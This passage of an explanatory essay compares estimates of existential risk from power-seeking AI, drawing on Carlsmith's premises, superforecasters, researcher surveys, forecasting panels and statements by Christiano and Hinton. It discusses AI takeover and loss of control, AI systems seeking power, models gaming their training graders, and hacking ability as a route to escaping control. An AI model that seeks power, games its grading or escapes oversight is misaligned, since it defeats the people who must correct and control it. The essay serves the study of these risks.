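The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to estimate how likely Carlsmith's premises were to be true. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views and revised their answers. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares their final median estimates from May 2023 with his own.

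| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They expected capable systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but doubted that the systems would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Their lower estimates for Power-seeking and Disempowerment together account for a 21-fold difference between the two columns. The last premise is largely a value judgement, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence of good judgement on it.

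Their estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, because the median of a group's overall estimates need not equal the product of its medians for each step. But such a gap would also appear if splitting an argument into steps lowered people's estimates.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' figures, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and they have less of a record on questions about the distant future. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. In 2021 he had warned that most of the people he discussed these issues with were friends and colleagues who already worried about them.

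### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), predates most of the systems discussed so far. It was conducted in autumn 2023 and drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. Each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

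| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency shows that a difference of five percentage points means little here.

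Wording made an even larger difference to forecasts of progress. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question asked about every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Many researchers therefore seem to doubt the premise that such systems would seek power in particular, although 82% thought it likely or very likely that they would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

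Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey's questions are framed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the four wordings used gave similar results. That is a good answer to the worry that one odd question produced the headline figure, but it is less reassuring about a bias that all four wordings share, such as one from asking for a percentage. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

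A newer and larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their biggest worry about AI rather than estimate a probability. Only 3% named an existential risk. This is compatible with the earlier survey, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. But it shows that a median estimate of 5% does not mean the typical researcher spends much time worrying about losing control.

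*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Low estimates from these experts may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments. However, people who already find the arguments plausible are more likely to study them, so higher estimates among those who know AI safety do not prove that the arguments are good.

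### Forecasting panels

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

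| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a disaster killed that many people.

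These figures don't measure loss of control, because a terrorist who used AI to design a disease could cause such a catastrophe even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. They put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts. This fits the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises, where they rated serious trouble from AI as much more likely than humanity's permanent defeat.

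### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

Some of the highest recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was about 50% if development continued as fast as possible.

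A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His evidence included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

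On motive, Christiano worries that models are learning to game the grading in training. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, Christiano's figures imply that a superintelligence built in that time would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over. Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities for Alignment difficulty, Power-seeking and Disempowerment multiply to about 10%. Christiano is therefore more pessimistic about control, but the two differ more on timing. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that a lower level of capability would arrive over nearly 50 years.

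At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe alongside other experts' estimates, which range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%. It notes that some of these estimates are for extinction and others for permanent disempowerment, so they are not strictly comparable.

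### Disagreement about timing

Much of the public argument concerns when very capable AI will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that AI would improve itself enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil, who expects shortages of computing power to slow research, put the chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

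They agreed that this difference was not huge, and that a serious plan was needed even if the chance was only 20%. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. The second disagreement is more relevant to loss of control, because Erdil could be wrong about the date and still be right that the systems would be safe.

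Patel, the host, has moved towards the earlier dates. He had long argued that models' weakness at learning on the job limited their usefulness, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. One reader objected that people who use AI at work every day see no sign of this.

### Two kinds of sceptic

The estimate below 0.01% comes from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that machines have no such history. This is a fair reply to the assumption that intelligence brings ambition, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence. An estimate as low as LeCun's requires near certainty that the instrumental convergence argument fails.

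Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through society, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate a probability. They are right that a figure of 5% here does not have the same backing as an insurer's figure for house fires. But governments have to decide how cautious to be with or without a number, and refusing to estimate the risk doesn't make it small. Carlsmith defends his own figures only as a more precise statement of his beliefs for critics than a phrase such as "significant risk".

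### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of an AI takeover yet, but researchers have scored many forecasts of AI progress. In recent years, most of the large errors in the progress forecasts have been underestimates.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

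The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were even further off. Their combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI released its AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture three years after the survey.

People who follow AI closely have made better predictions over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

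| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

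Forecasters predicted AI performance quite well in mathematics but overestimated it in software repair. Hacking was among the skills they underestimated most, and it matters more than most of the others for whether a system could escape control. They also expected public concern to grow more than it did, which is a poor sign for anyone relying on public alarm to slow development.

Forecasts from 2026 may again be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on May 8, before the survey closed. The panel's median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050, assuming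 such AI arrives before 2100.

Over a longer period, experts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

### Why the risk forecasts are hard to score

A record of underestimating AI progress is a reason to take early dates for highly capable systems more seriously, and so to raise one's estimate for the Possibility premise. It is not evidence about whether such systems would seek power or defeat people who resisted them, the premises on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most.

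Accuracy on short-term questions also does not show whom to trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

If AI development continues at full speed and no takeover has happened by November 2029, that outcome will be only weak evidence about which estimates were better. Someone who had put the chance of takeover by then at 50% would have given this outcome a 50% chance, and someone who had put it at 1% would have given it 99%. The outcome would favour the lower estimate by about two to one, which is too little to change a confident person's mind. Between estimates of 5% and 1%, the ratio would be only 1.04 to one. If governments slowed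 development in the meantime, Christiano's even odds would go untested, because he gave them for a world in which nobody slows down.
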